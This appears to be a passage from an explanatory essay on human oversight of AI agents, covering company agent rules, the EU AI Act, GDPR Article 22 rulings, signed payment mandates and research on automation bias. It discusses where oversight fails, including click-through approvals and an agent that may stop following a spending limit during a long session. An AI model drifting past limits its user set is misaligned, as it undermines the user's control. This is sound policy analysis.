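All three companies want their models to accept being stopped, and they prefer an unfinished task to one finished by breaking a limit. OpenAI tells the agent to notify the user and ask for a wider scope. Anthropic tells Claude it can simply report that it sees no way to do the task as specified.

The rules differ more in how they handle doubt before the agent reaches a limit. If a user asks for a trip without mentioning money, OpenAI wants the agent and the user to agree on a budget first, whereas Anthropic leaves Claude more freedom to judge whether to ask. An agreed budget gives the user something definite to check later. Relying on judgment saves the user from having to discuss a budget for a $12 train ticket, but makes the agent's behavior harder to predict. Microsoft's ranking establishes what should happen when finishing a task conflicts with human control, but not how often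 the agent should ask, because developers could claim that an agent with 300 prompts and one with a single stop button both put people in control.

OpenAI and Anthropic agree that agents shouldn't ask users to confirm every step, but their agreement is weaker support for that view than it looks. Both companies sell agents, and customers find an agent more useful when it interrupts them less.

### The EU AI Act on human oversight

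The EU's AI Act doesn't require a person to approve every action. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, assess whether people can repay a loan or grade exams. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

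Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output. This is a modest requirement, since people can know that they tend to click through prompts and still do it. The article sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

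The strictest rule concerns systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately verified it, though the Act allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. If each person independently caught 60% of false matches, the two together would catch 84%. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because both people are likely to make mistakes on the same faces.

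These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on new dates. Article 14 would apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The high-risk list would cover an agent that screens job applicants for an employer, but not one that books its user's holiday.

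### When human involvement counts

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as an automatic refusal of credit. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

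European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that a company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having an employee click "approve". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who signs off on 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which would make that standard hard to meet.

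Courts have also examined whether human sign-off has any real effect. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated on suspicion of fraud. Uber argued that its staff had been involved, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. It held that the score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to sign a contract, so a loan officer's final approval doesn't necessarily make the decision human. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court considered who had real authority, not only who had formal authority.

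The Digital Omnibus, which would also reform cookie consent, would loosen Article 22 slightly by clarifying that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions that organisations make about them, so it doesn't determine when someone's own agent must ask before buying a ticket. Its test for human involvement is still useful for such agents, because a user who sees only "Allow this command?" would probably fail the standard that applies to a loan officer reviewing an automated decision.

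### Signing the limits in advance

Payment companies normally assume that a person is present for a card payment and has chosen to buy something. If an agent pays while the customer is asleep, the bank and the shop need some proof that the customer authorised the payment.

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with more than 60 partner organisations. The protocol uses mandates, which are digital records of what the user has authorised. Each mandate has a cryptographic signature that lets others detect any later change. If the user is present, the agent finds a product and the user confirms the purchase by signing a mandate for that exact basket and price, which leaves proof of the confirmation.

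If the user won't be present when the purchase is made, they sign an intent mandate in advance. It sets conditions such as the kind of product, the highest price and the period in which the agent may buy. For example, a user could authorise the agent to buy two concert tickets at up to $150 each as soon as sales open. The agent can buy once it finds an offer that meets the conditions, without asking again. The signed record shows the bank and the seller what the user agreed to, and can help settle a dispute over who should bear the loss.

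An intent mandate is a standing rule for payments, close to the scope of autonomy that OpenAI describes. Its main advantage over an instruction in a chat is that software outside the model can check it. The agent may stop following a $150 limit during a long session, but a payment system that checks the mandate will still reject a $200 ticket.

Like other standing rules, it also lets the agent buy the wrong thing while staying within the limits. If a user signs a mandate for a non-stop flight to London on March 15 for up to $1,200, the agent could buy a $1,140 ticket that allows no luggage and no refund. A cap of $200 per purchase also allows ten purchases to cost $2,000, so a user who wants to limit the loss needs to cap the total as well. The signature proves only that the user signed. Someone who accepts a long list of conditions without reading it has given the same kind of consent as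 someone who clicks through a prompt, but for many purchases at once.

### Skill and accountability

The theory of when a machine should ask the user treats the user's catch rate as fixed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued in August 2026 that agents lower it by wearing down the judgment people need for oversight. If they are right, a low catch rate is a poor reason to remove people from decisions, because removing them would weaken their judgment further. They propose giving overseers better support instead.

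Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to watch for the rare failure. The operator then loses practice, yet has to take over when conditions are unusual and the job takes more skill. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even motivated people can't keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

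Both parts of the argument have some evidence behind them. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that skills can fade, and in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, more informative prompts helped people refuse unsafe actions. But each participant in that experiment judged only 12 actions, and nobody has shown that better prompts would preserve someone's judgment over a year of supervising agents. Doing part of the work by hand might preserve it better, but would use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

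Accountability is another reason to keep people involved. If an agent wrongly dismisses an employee or empties a bank account, somebody has to explain the decision and put it right. Unlike a model, a named person who approved the action can pay damages or lose a professional licence, and knowing this may make them more careful.

A required approval can put the blame on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A user who approved "python3 setup.py" as the fortieth prompt of the day is in that position.

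A company can also be held accountable for a machine's action that no person approved. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after the airline's chatbot gave the customer wrong information about bereavement fares, though no employee had approved the answer. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent errors by whatever method works best, including methods without confirmation prompts.

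In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic argued that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company instead wants people to be able to monitor agents and intervene when it matters. Article 14 of the EU AI Act similarly requires that people be able to override and stop a system.

Letting users intervene at any time avoids approval fatigue but depends even more on the skill that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi fear people will lose. With a prompt, the user at least knows that a decision is due. Without one, the user has to notice the problem, recognise that it is serious and act before the agent has finished. An irreversible payment that takes two seconds would go through before the user could press a stop button.

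Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan who studies governments' use of algorithms, makes a different objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Worse, the requirement can legitimise a flawed algorithm. An agency can defend it by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and then blame the official when something goes wrong.

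Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system. Officials who rule on benefits or bail have far more power over others than a traveller who approves a hotel, so a public review of every shopping agent would be excessive. The requirement for evidence is easier to apply to these agents. A company that relies on a confirmation prompt as a safeguard could plant some bad actions in a test and publish how many its users catch.

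Green and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi agree that people often oversee machines badly, but draw different conclusions. Better support for overseers is the right remedy if it helps them catch enough errors to make a system acceptable. If it doesn't, giving the system less power is safer, however many people have to sign off on what it does.
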